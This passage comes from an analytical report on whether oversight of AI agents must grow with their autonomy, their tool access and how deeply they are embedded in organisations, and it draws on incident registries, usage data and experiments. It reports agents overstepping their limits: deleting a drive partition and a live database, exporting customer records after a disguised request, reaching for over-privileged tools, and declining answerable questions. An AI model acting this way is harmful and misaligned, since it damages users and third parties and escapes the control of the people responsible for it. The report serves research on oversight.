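| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or other people | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
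| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but there is no real chance to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tries to stop the agent or take over, and does not regain control | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| No effective repair | Those affected can't undo or correct the outcome | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | Over time, the agent departs from its role or the user's wishes | 43 (9%) | 13 (5%) |
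| Overextension of delegated authority | Permission given for one purpose extends to others | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| Unhealthy dependency | Users come to rely on the agent for support, judgement or work they once managed themselves | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |

Every failure mode occurs in both autonomy bands. The largest relative difference is in whether there was a timely opportunity to stop the agent. Of the 60 incidents without one, 54 are in the high band. Boundary violations make up the same share of incidents in both bands. Wang and colleagues caution that the counts describe publicly reported cases, and they draw no inference from differences in size. They rely mainly on comparing how each failure unfolds.

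In the low-band cases with no timely intervention, an error typically reaches its audience in the same step that produces it. For example, Apple's AI summaries sent out a notification that a darts player had won a championship whose final had not yet taken place. In the high-band cases, the agent carries out a series of operations, so in principle somebody could step in partway through. At a financial services firm, a reconciliation agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone disguised the request as routine administration. An approval step before the export would have given an employee the chance to refuse, but there was none, and the log recorded the export only after the data had left.

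In the cases with no effective repair, the harm usually comes from a statement at low autonomy and from an action at high autonomy. At the low end, Microsoft Copilot wrongly told users that a German journalist was guilty of crimes he had only covered, and the false result came back three days after its removal. At the high end, a user asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear one project's cache, and it deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the files largely failed.

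Actions can also affect people who never dealt with the agent. In another case, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed a member who had no connection with the agent or its user from a waiting list, and could not put that person back. Wang and colleagues observe that the person who delegates, the person who is harmed and the person who must repair the harm are often different, and that part of the responsibility belongs to whoever configured the agent. This supports the claim that the need for accountability rises with autonomy, because someone who loses a place on a waiting list can seek redress only if someone else has a duty to answer for it.

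Autonomy probably doesn't explain all of these differences. The Antigravity deletion was irreversible because of the command the agent could run, which is a matter of tool access. Autonomy better explains why the user had no chance to refuse than why the files were lost. The low-autonomy band also contains many chatbots and voice assistants, which have little power to delete or buy anything.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the corpus spans 2016 to 2026 and that most high-autonomy incidents are recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products. Because the corpus contains only failures, it also cannot show whether autonomy makes failure more likely.

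### How much freedom people give agents

Usage data include the many occasions when nothing goes wrong. By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action, but they can choose to approve everything automatically. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

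Anthropic interprets this as a shift in oversight from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in. In Baum and Laux's terms, a gate becomes a switch. A switch protects only while somebody is watching, so a higher interruption rate is reassuring only if people interrupt at the right moments. The reasons for interruptions do not establish whether they do. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, while 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because the user already had enough help. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more correction.

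Between August and December, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. This counts against the simplest version of the autonomy claim, that less human involvement always means worse results. But the models and the staff may both have improved in those months, and an agent can do damage while completing a task successfully.

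Anthropic also examined tool calls (individual uses of a tool by an agent) from customers who build their own products on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of calls on tasks of minimal complexity, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex tasks. One likely explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If complex tasks also go wrong more often, which Anthropic did not measure, people are less involved in the tasks where errors are more common.

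Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but in a sample of 998,481 calls that is still about 8,000 actions.

Claude produced these figures by rating the complexity, human involvement and reversibility of each call, because Anthropic could not read the underlying data for privacy reasons. Where staff could check the ratings, Claude sometimes saw human involvement that did not exist, so 87% and 67% are upper limits on the human involvement it could observe. But some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. The calls come from one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half involve software engineering, where results are relatively easy to test. Anthropic argues against rules requiring human approval of every action. Its data give some support to that view, but the company also has a commercial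 interest in it.

Businesses that build agents for their own staff or customers appear more cautious than Claude Code's experienced users. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 development teams. Their main results come from the 86 surveyed systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 systems with data on human intervention, 68% run for fewer than ten steps before a person intervenes (ten or fewer, according to the abstract), and 47% for fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams set the sequence of tasks in advance. One health-insurance agent, for instance, always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with rigorous checks on the agent's output.

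The teams restrict autonomy mainly because they don't trust the agents to be reliable. When Pan and colleagues asked practitioners about their priorities in development, 38% put core technical performance first and only 3% put governance first. This suggests that many developers respond to the risks they see in autonomy with fixed workflows and human checks, but don't necessarily record who owns the agent or answers for its failures. Their caution also makes it harder to compare incidents across levels of autonomy, because firms may allow long unattended runs only for agents that have proved reliable.

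Pan and colleagues recruited respondents largely through conferences, online courses and professional networks, and collected their data between April and November 2025. They warn against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The survey also did not measure whether systems with shorter runs caused less harm.

### When a person has to take over

Older research on automation has an advantage over these sources because experimenters can set how much a machine does. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 such experiments and ranked the systems by degree of automation. The degree rises when a machine takes over later stages of a task, from gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out an action, or does more of the work within a stage.

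More automation improved routine performance and reduced people's workload. But when the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and understood the situation less well. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that a taller tree falls harder. The harm was most likely once automation began to select actions as well as analyse information. The invoice agent would make that change if it went from flagging mismatched invoices for a clerk to deciding which ones to pay.

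Greater automation can raise total losses even when the agent makes fewer errors, because the person checking its work may miss more of them. Suppose it halves the error rate on invoices from 2% to 1%, but the clerk, now less familiar with the work, misses 40% of errors instead of 10%. The share of invoices with an uncaught error then doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%. If she missed only 15%, the share would fall to 0.15%, and the firm would be better off with the more autonomous agent.

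Researchers disagree about whether the effect occurs in real workplaces. The pooled experiments included few professional operators in complex settings. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning tested the prediction with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator and reported no such trade-offs. Wickens and others replied that limitations of the simulation and its measures weakened this conclusion. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms and remained sceptical that the effect applies to complex work.

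A more recent experiment fits the original prediction. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave participants a simulated air traffic control task in which the automation sometimes failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft. Participants with the lower degree of automation resolved the missed conflicts faster.

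It is uncertain how far these findings extend to AI agents, which handle more open-ended tasks than a conflict-detection aid does. The participants also had to monitor one system and take over immediately, whereas a clerk may not check the invoice agent's work until the next morning. This delay could make the problem worse, but the clerk may also have more time to investigate than an air traffic controller does.

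### Why low autonomy does not make an agent safe

The strongest evidence that the need for oversight rises with autonomy concerns the chance to intervene. Longer unattended runs leave fewer points at which a person can stop an error, and the experiments suggest that people may also become worse at recovering from failures. There is much less evidence that total harm rises, because the registry cannot be used to compare levels of autonomy and the usage data do not measure harm. The case for a named owner is stronger, because when an agent acts with nobody present, no clerk is close to the error and the firm has to decide in advance who answers for it.

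An agent with little autonomy is not necessarily safe. Anthropic had Claude score tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy, then averaged the scores for each group of similar actions. The scores are mainly useful for comparing actions, and some of the actions may have been simulated.

| Action | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
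| Retrieving patients' medical records for users who ask | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Checking whether a computer system is running properly | 8.0 | 1.1 |

An agent that retrieves one patient's record on request has little autonomy, but it can still show the record to the wrong person. An agent that checks a server every minute may run unattended for months with little at stake. A firm that wrote strict rules only for its most autonomous agents would therefore burden the server-checking agent while neglecting the one that handles patient records.

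Agents with low autonomy also do harm when people act on their output. The consulting firm Deloitte used an AI tool to produce a A$440,000 report for the Australian government, and delivered it with fabricated references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Wang and colleagues class this as a low-autonomy case in which nobody detected the error in time. Deloitte's staff could have checked the references before delivery, but an academic outside the firm found the errors after publication.

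Kumar and colleagues separately coded cases in which a person acted on an AI system's output. The full registry has 36 such records, and 31 of them involved realised harm. The comparison of 8% with 54% excludes these cases because it covers only events in which the agent itself acted. Because the registry is selective, the records cannot show how often such harm occurs, but leaving them out makes low autonomy look safer than it is.

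The formal structure a firm needs also changes with an agent's autonomy. If a clerk uses the invoice agent only to look up account numbers and enters each payment herself, an approval step before payment adds little, since she already makes the decision. She needs a reliable source to check the account number against, and the firm needs a record of what the agent showed her. If the agent pays without her, the more useful rules limit how much it may pay in a day, assign someone to monitor it and give that person the means to stop it.

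## Does the need rise with the number of tools?

Giving the invoice agent "more tools" can mean giving it a longer list of tools, more powerful tools, or tools that become dangerous when used together. These changes often occur together, but they affect the need for oversight and accountability differently.

An agent with n tools has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of tools. Going from 10 tools to 50 therefore raises the number of pairs from 45 to 1,225, about 27 times as many. Most pairs, such as a tool for reading invoices and one for reading purchase orders, are harmless.

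One tool can also create a greater need for oversight than many. An agent with fifty read-only tools cannot change any records, but an agent with one tool that runs whatever code it writes can alter or delete anything its credentials allow. If a firm required special approval only for agents with more than 20 tools, it would review the first agent but not the second.

### The kinds of tool that agents use

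Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort 177,436 public agent tools by what they let an agent do. Developers published the tools between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Stein collected 19,388 MCP servers, small programs that each offer one or more tools, from the code-hosting site GitHub and a registry called Smithery. Fourteen human experts each checked 100 tools and agreed with 81% of Claude's labels for the kinds in this table.

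| Kind of tool | Narrow example | General-purpose example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: reads data | Search for tickets on Ticketmaster | Search the internet | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning: analyses data or ideas | Work through biomedical questions | Check any website for accessibility | 13% | 3% |
| Action: changes something outside the agent | Send cryptocurrency | Operate a computer with mouse clicks | 36% | 65% |

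A narrow tool gives an agent access to a constrained environment, such as a single company's ticketing service, while a general-purpose tool gives it access to an unconstrained one, such as the whole web.

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. A count of published tools would understate this shift towards more powerful tools, because general-purpose servers stayed at about 21% of published servers while their share of downloads grew from 41% to 50%. Of those general-purpose downloads, 94% involved the ability to act.

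Stein estimated the stakes by matching tools to occupations in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database. Workers surveyed for the database report how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and money. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance is an exception, with more action tools than expected given its stakes. The number of public servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

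These ratings describe the occupation rather than the tool. A tool that processes medical images gets the high rating of medical work, even though it cannot prescribe a drug. A tool for editing suppliers' bank details might be given the lower rating of a bookkeeping clerk, however much money it could divert.

Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use because they count installations, not how often an agent calls a tool. They leave out remotely hosted servers and the connectors built into chatbots. Stein also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a calendar server has one tool for reading and nine for making changes, one installation adds nine uses to the action category, even if the agent only reads. Stein cautions that the data might mostly reflect what developers try out rather than what companies use every day.

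Downloads also do not show which permissions a firm grants, whether a person approves the agent's actions, or whether the tools harm anyone. The rise from 27% to 65% is therefore evidence that agents have more opportunities to do harm, but it does not establish that they do more harm.

### Does a longer list lead to more mistakes?

A model usually reads a description of every available tool before it chooses one. Long lists use up its context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. In an example from Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, the descriptions of 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes. Anthropic also says that choosing the wrong tool is among the most common failures, especially when tools have similar names, such as one that notifies a user and another that notifies a channel.

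Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much the number of tools matters. *HumanMCP* (2026) gave three small models 500 requests each with 10, 50 and 100 tools. Their accuracy in finding the right tool was about ten percentage points lower with 100 tools than with 10. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy, for instance, fell from 98.4% to 88.2%. In *ToolDreamer* (2025), GPT-4.1 performed about equally well with 10 to 128 tools.

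The models differ, and the extra tools may differ too. *ToolDreamer* drew its extra tools at random, so few of them probably resembled the right one. Similar tools seem to cause more errors. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) expanded a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 and found that accuracy sometimes fell. The paper attributes this to near-duplicates, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions.

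In some tests, newer models lose less accuracy when many tools are loaded. Anthropic compared loading every tool description at the start with letting the model search for tools when it needed them. Search raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74%, but that of the newer Opus 4.5 only from 79.5% to 88.1%, so the difference between the two methods shrank from 25 points to about nine. These were internal tests of a feature the company was promoting, and its announcement gives little detail. Anthropic still warns in its developer documentation that accuracy declines when an agent loads more than 30 to 50 tools at once.

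*Eta Given Delta* (2026) reports an even smaller effect when GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro diagnosed software systems. Removing two unhelpful sets of tools did not significantly change accuracy, while removing the useful set clearly lowered it. But with only 25 runs per model and condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

Other recent tests suggest that the problem persists, and that even five tools can be too many if four of them are plausible distractions. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) varied the number of tools shown to the model according to the request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 93.1% of the time with these adaptive lists, compared with 87.1% when it always saw five tools. The difference was larger on requests for which the search system had included the right tool but not ranked it first, where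 the model chose correctly 76.8% of the time with adaptive lists and 60.9% with five tools.

*Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most realistic test for a large company. Its 1,588 tasks draw on a changing catalogue of overlapping tools, some with outdated descriptions, much as if each department maintained its own tools. The best system completed 42.3% of the tasks. It found 90% of the tools it needed, but about four in five of the tools it retrieved were irrelevant.

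Qiao and colleagues then gave another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, progressively cleaner sets of tools. Its success rate rose when they removed tools from unrelated domains, and again when they left only relevant, current ones. Telling it the best sequence of tools brought no further improvement. Unsuitable tools therefore caused some of the failures, but many tasks failed for other reasons.

How software presents tools to an agent can matter more than how many there are. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), an agent running on a Qwen model completed 90% of tasks with either 42 or 200 tools, but could not run with 2,000 because the tool descriptions overflowed its context window. When it called the tools by writing code instead, it completed 90% even with 2,000. The test had only ten tasks, so each accounts for ten percentage points.

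Comparisons are harder to interpret when the tasks also differ. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), accuracy fell sharply as more tools became available, but the tasks with more tools were also more complex. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) avoids this problem by asking the same questions with and without a single unnecessary tool. The extra tool made models decline some questions they could otherwise answer, so a tool can change an agent's behaviour even when the agent never uses it.

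These experiments measure correct choices and completed tasks rather than harm. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the longer list in *HumanMCP* raised the share of wrong choices from 1.6% to 11.8%. The need for oversight depends on what the wrongly chosen tool can do. The longer list would be a serious danger if every wrong choice sent money to the wrong account, but an invoice agent that opens a purchase order when it needed a delivery note usually loses only a few seconds.

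Letting an agent search for tools also leaves its action space unchanged. An agent that reads the descriptions of three tools at a time, but can find 2,000 by searching, can still use all 2,000. Search may fix the accuracy problem without changing the powers that the firm must supervise.

### Does wider access lead to more harm?

A powerful tool can add risk even to tasks that don't need it, because agents do not always choose the weakest tool that would work. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that in an earlier benchmark, ToolPrivBench, models often selected a tool with more privileges (rights to read and change things) than the task required, and did so more often after a temporary failure. For example, if the invoice agent's supplier lookup stopped responding, the agent might open the same record with the editing tool.

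*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether access leads to harm. The researchers rebuilt 96 publicly reported incidents as offline simulations. Nearly every simulation had a matched control that lacked only the feature blamed for the incident.

One simulation reproduces the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent. The agent has to fix a bug and will normally run the software's automated tests to check its work. The tests use the live database in one version and a temporary one in the control. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions in the first version and in none of the 15 control sessions. The task and the number of tools were the same in both, so the difference came from what the tools could reach.

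Across all the simulations, five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, against at most 1% of control sessions. The control rate is low partly because Wang, Alam and colleagues designed the controls so that even a reckless agent should be unable to cause the harm. The high rate when hazards were present is more informative. But the hazards also include malicious instructions and faulty components, so these rates do not isolate the effect of tool access.

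The 19 simulations of "unchecked authority" are more relevant, because in them the agent could take a high-impact action for which a human process would require a confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope. Depending on the model, harm occurred in 29% to 44% of sessions. When a simulated user had to confirm actions, the models caused no harm, but this user approved only what the task had asked for, and a person with many requests to review would probably be less reliable.

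Unchecked authority was also common among the 72 incidents in the catalogue that had harmed someone outside a test, and was the main cause of 21. Another 23 involved a wrong target, such as the wrong file, recipient or amount. Sixty-two of the 72 had no attacker. AI models assigned these causes, and when another model relabelled the incidents without seeing the first labels, it agreed on the cause in 55 of the 72. The catalogue also depends on which incidents became public, and a deleted database probably attracts more attention than a wrong answer.

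Similar evidence from ordinary deployments is scarce. The Agent Incident Registry cannot provide it, because Kumar and colleagues left tool privilege out of their analysis for lack of data. Incident reports would be much more useful if they listed the agent's tools and credentials, and which of these it needed for its task. Researchers could then look for harm that came from unnecessary access.

### Tools that are dangerous together

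Some tools are acceptable on their own but dangerous in combination. Suppose the invoice agent can edit suppliers' bank details but cannot release payments. If it enters a wrong account number, the person who makes the payment may notice. If the agent can release payments but cannot edit the details, it can pay only into accounts that somebody else has entered. With both tools, it could enter a wrong account number and pay into that account without anyone else being involved.

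With both tools, the agent can copy a false account number from an invoice into the supplier file and pay that account a minute later. A clerk who compares the payment with the file will find that they match, because the agent has already changed the file. The second tool therefore makes errors harder to catch as well as more expensive.

Firms separate these duties among human clerks for the same reason. The rule is easier to break with an agent, since an engineer can add the second tool without changing anybody's job. Splitting the work between two agents helps only if they don't make the same mistake. If both run on the same model and read the same invoice, both may accept the false account number. A clerk who phones the supplier on a number from an old contract gets information that doesn't depend on the invoice.

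Dangerous combinations of tools can also arise across agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how the permissions of several agents in a company may combine. For example, one agent might update the supplier file while another pays from it. The firm then has the dangerous combination even though neither agent has both tools, and an owner who reviews only her own agent could easily miss it. The paper proposes looking for such combinations at the design stage and using the results to decide where the firm needs approval steps or narrower permissions.

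Nobody will review 1,225 pairs of tools one by one, but a firm can rule out most of them. Suppose 45 of an agent's 50 tools only read data and the other five can act. A pair of reading tools cannot change anything, so the firm can rule out 990 pairs, leaving 235. Removing one action tool would eliminate another 49 pairs, whereas removing a reading tool would eliminate only five.

Tools that read data still matter in the remaining pairs. A tool for reading salaries and a tool for sending email are each ordinary, but an agent that has both can email salary data to a stranger.

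Counting pairs of tools does not work when a tool can run code, because a short program can both read the salary file and send it. An agent with only this tool has no pairs, but it still has the dangerous combination of abilities. For such agents, the firm has to review which files, accounts and networks the code can reach.

### Limiting an agent to what its task needs

The principle of least privilege is that a person or program should have only the access its job requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the ideal of setting permissions for each task to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. Companies settled for permissions based on an employee's role, because nobody could change them for every task. An agent receives its tasks as text that software can process, so a system can work out the necessary permissions each time.

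*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes five levels at which least privilege can apply. For the invoice agent, the limits might be:

| Level | Possible limit on the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| List of tools | It sees the payment tool only during the payment run |
| Individual call | It can use the payment tool only when the current step requires a payment |
| Details of the call | It can pay only suppliers already on file, and no more than €5,000 at a time |
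| Data returned | It sees the last four digits of an account number |
| Delegation | A second agent that helps it read invoices cannot make payments |

The first row could mean hiding a tool or withholding the access behind it. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) tests a method that hides tools until the agent needs them. When a user asks to move a dentist's appointment, the agent first sees only the calendar search tool. The update tool appears once the agent has found the appointment, and the delete tool stays hidden throughout. In a test with 100 tools and 102 artificial tasks, the method used about 90% fewer tokens than showing every tool.

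Hiding a tool is a weak safeguard if the agent can reach the same records another way, for example by running code with the same credential. Withholding the credential is a stronger safeguard because, as *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* points out, an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however capable it becomes.

Firms often find least privilege hard to apply because they don't know in advance what an agent will have to do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one software repository. The same general-purpose agent may have to change the code an hour later. Giving it broad access from the start saves work, but leaves it with unnecessary powers during the first task.

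Removing too many tools can also make an agent fail more often. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) tested an agent on simulated retail customer-service tasks. Its success rate fell from 67% to 24% when it lacked one of the reading tools it needed. The agent kept all its action tools, so it could still make changes but lacked some of the information to make them correctly. A firm that wants to reduce an agent's powers should usually begin with action tools and access to sensitive data, rather than try to make the list of tools as short as possible.

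*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging these limits by the attacks they prevent and also by wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users. Wrong refusals might also create new risks. ToolPrivBench suggests that models turn to more powerful tools after a failure, so a limit on the weaker tool could push the agent towards the stronger one unless the firm restricts both.

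### Who should own the tools?

Someone has to decide how much access each task requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides this work among three parties. Developers should limit an agent's permissions to its current task, and deploying organisations should decide which actions need fresh authorisation. Cloud platforms should provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks. A deploying firm still has to divide its share among its staff.

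One option is to give each tool an owner. The treasurer could own the payment tool, and the head of procurement could own the tool for editing bank details. Both understand what a mistake would cost, and both could withdraw the tool from an agent that misused it. This works well for tools with serious consequences, because deciding whether to grant access requires knowledge of the business.

But the owner of a single tool may overlook how it combines with others. If an engineer requests both tools for the invoice agent, the treasurer and the head of procurement may each approve one, since each request is reasonable alone. Somebody must therefore see the full list of the agent's tools, and for a single agent this can be its named owner. Where many agents share tools and records, the firm needs a platform owner, a person or team in charge of the system that gives all agents their tools.

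A platform owner is also more practical for large numbers of low-stakes tools. Appointing a separate owner for each of 50 tools that read public data would create a lot of paperwork and prevent little harm. Tools may appear faster than a firm can appoint owners. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of newly published MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. In a catalogue like the one in *Δτ-Bench*, where departments keep replacing their tools, a central owner could remove duplicates and correct outdated descriptions.

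The platform owner probably knows less about payments than the treasurer, so a firm with many agents may need both. The treasurer would approve access to the payment tool, while the platform owner would keep the records and block the request if the agent could already edit bank details. The agent's named owner would still have to explain a wrong payment. This division follows from the arguments about harm and combinations, but researchers do not appear to have tested it against simpler arrangements.

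For a general-purpose tool such as a browser, it makes more sense to assign owners to the accounts an agent can reach through it than to the tool itself. Stein points out that a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has a clear purpose and a clear risk, whereas a browser can download a necessary file or a malicious one. An owner of the browser could not reasonably answer for everything an agent does on the web. If the accounts have owners, the treasurer can refuse to give the invoice agent a login for the firm's bank, whether the agent would pay through a dedicated tool or the bank's website.

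## Does the need rise as an agent becomes part of an organisation?

An invoice agent can become riskier without gaining any tools or freedom. If five departments come to rely on it and the clerks who once did the work move to other jobs, a wrong entry affects more people and fewer people can correct it. Colleagues may also treat the agent differently once it has a job title.

### Degrees of embedding

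Sekar and Tech propose a four-stage model of how agents become embedded in organisations. They theorise what moves an agent from one stage to the next, and expect roles, authority and governance to change along the way. The model is conceptual, so it gives a reason to expect the need for oversight to grow but does not measure any increase.

An outsider who wants to compare firms needs signs that are easier to observe. Four are useful:

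| Sign | Shallow embedding | Deep embedding | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people depend on the output | One clerk reads the agent's memos | Five departments and the treasurer use its entries | An error reaches further |
| Whether work stops without the agent | The clerk pays by hand that afternoon | No supplier gets paid until the agent is back | Switching it off becomes expensive |
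| Whether it has a recognised role | It is one program among many | It has a title and a place on the organisation chart | Colleagues may see it as the responsible party |
| Whether staff can still do the task | Every clerk can | One clerk can, and she retires in March | Few people can spot an error or take over |

An agent may be deeply embedded in an organisation by one sign and barely embedded by another. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* reports that agents in more than 4,000 Wells Fargo branches cut the time staff spend searching for information from ten minutes to 30 seconds. Many people use these agents, but they could presumably go back to slower searches. The article also reports that agents at the software company ServiceNow resolve more than 90% of its basic internal IT requests without a person. If those agents failed, the company would have to find people to handle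 the requests.

The second sign affects what a named owner can do. Suppose she suspects that the invoice agent has entered a wrong account number. The error would cost the firm €2,000, but a day without payments would cost €10,000 in late fees. She has the authority to stop the agent, but she will probably leave it running while she investigates. A deeply embedded agent therefore needs both an owner and a fallback, such as clerks who can run urgent payments by hand.

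Organisations that rely on AI tend to lose the human expertise they could fall back on. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) summarises a model in which this reliance gradually erodes workers' expertise. Poor incentives may lead firms in the model to spend too little on oversight and tolerate the loss of skill.

Good performance can weaken oversight too. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that more reliable AI can make it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it. If checking an invoice takes 50 cents' worth of a clerk's effort and one invoice in 100 is wrong, the firm must pay her at least €50 for each error she finds to make checking worthwhile. If one in 10,000 is wrong, it must pay at least €5,000. Firms are most likely to build their work around agents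 that rarely fail, so people may have the least reason to check the agents they depend on most.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* reaches a similar conclusion for individual workers. In its model, tiny differences in workers' ability to verify AI output can lead to sharply different behaviour, and some workers rationally delegate too much even when the AI improves their success at the task. These results are theoretical and don't establish how often firms end up in this position.

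### What a job title does to a reviewer

The best experimental evidence on embedding concerns the third sign, the recognised role. Wiles and colleagues asked managers to review five documents containing deliberate errors. Human-resources managers checked job descriptions, and finance managers checked budgets. Each manager had 20 minutes and could highlight, flag and comment on the text.

The documents were the same for everyone, but the researchers randomly varied what they told managers about the source. One group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Another read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on their department's organisation chart. The third group read the same about Alex, a human employee.

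The main measure of performance was the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of a manager's flags that mark real errors, with recall, the share of all errors that she flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a manager flags ten passages in documents that contain 20 errors, and seven of those flags are correct, the manager has a precision of 70%, a recall of 35% and an F1 score of about 0.47. This is close to the average in the experiment.

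Managers could also request another reviewer. Almost all did so when asking had no consequences, so the researchers tied reward tickets to the request. A manager who asked for help gained three tickets if she had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if she had caught more. Finally, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the organisation's leadership and the AI system.

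Across all managers, the AI-employee label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome compared with the AI-tool label. The F1 score, for example, differed by less than 0.01. The picture changes when managers are split by whether their own organisation already lists AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart:

| Outcome | No agents on chart: AI tool | No agents on chart: change with AI employee | Agents on chart: AI tool | Agents on chart: change with AI employee |
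|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.49 | +0.015 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Errors caught (recall) | 42% | +1.5 points | 37% | −7.1 points |
| Flags that were correct (precision) | 71% | −1.2 points | 70% | −7.7 points |
| Requests for another review, with stakes | 45% | −3.1 points | 50% | +22.1 points |
| Accountability assigned to oneself | 62% | +0.5 points | 51% | −9.3 points |
| Accountability assigned to the AI system | 12% | +1.7 points | 19% | +8.4 points |

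In organisations that already list agents, the label lowered the F1 score by about 16% and raised requests for further review by about 44%. Managers also took less accountability themselves and assigned more to the AI. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass quotes how people at one company talk about an agent called Kevin: "Kevin made a mistake. Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

Kropp told Fortune that the extra requests amounted to passing the buck. They can also be read more favourably, because managers on average caught fewer than half the errors and so were often right to ask for help. In organisations with agents on their organisation charts, the AI-employee label raised by about 17 percentage points the share of managers whose request matched their performance.

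The extra reviews might make up for the weaker checking. Suppose a second reviewer would catch 37% of the errors a manager missed, and managers are equally likely to ask for help however many errors they missed. With the AI-tool label, managers catch 37% of errors and half of them ask for help, so the firm catches about 49% of errors overall. With the AI-employee label, managers catch only 30% but 72% of them ask for help, so the firm also catches about 49%, but needs 44% more second reviews to do so. If the label also reduces the second reviewer's catch rate to 30%, the total falls to 45%. The experiment did not include the second review, so it cannot show which case is more realistic.

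### Conflicting accounts of the experiment

The table's figures come from the March 2026 draft. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* covers a July version with a new subtitle, *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, and also reports a fall of about 16%.

*Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary by BCG, the consulting firm that employs most of the researchers, instead says that managers identified 18% fewer errors. The 16% is the fall in the F1 score, which also depends on false alarms. Recall fell by about 19%, so the 18% is probably the fall in recall, calculated slightly differently.

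More importantly, BCG's summary and Rogelberg's (2026) Fortune article, *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, both omit that the effect appeared only in organisations that already list agents. Readers of either could easily conclude that the label makes managers in general less careful, but the experiment found no such effect in the full sample.

The figure of more than 1,200 managers in some accounts refers to the survey. Of the 1,261 people who took it, 857 completed the experiment and 813 also passed an attention check. The F1, precision and recall results are based only on the 713 who submitted reviewed documents.

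The draft dates the start of the experiment to January 2025, which appears to be a mistake. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the dates as 9 to 16 January 2026.

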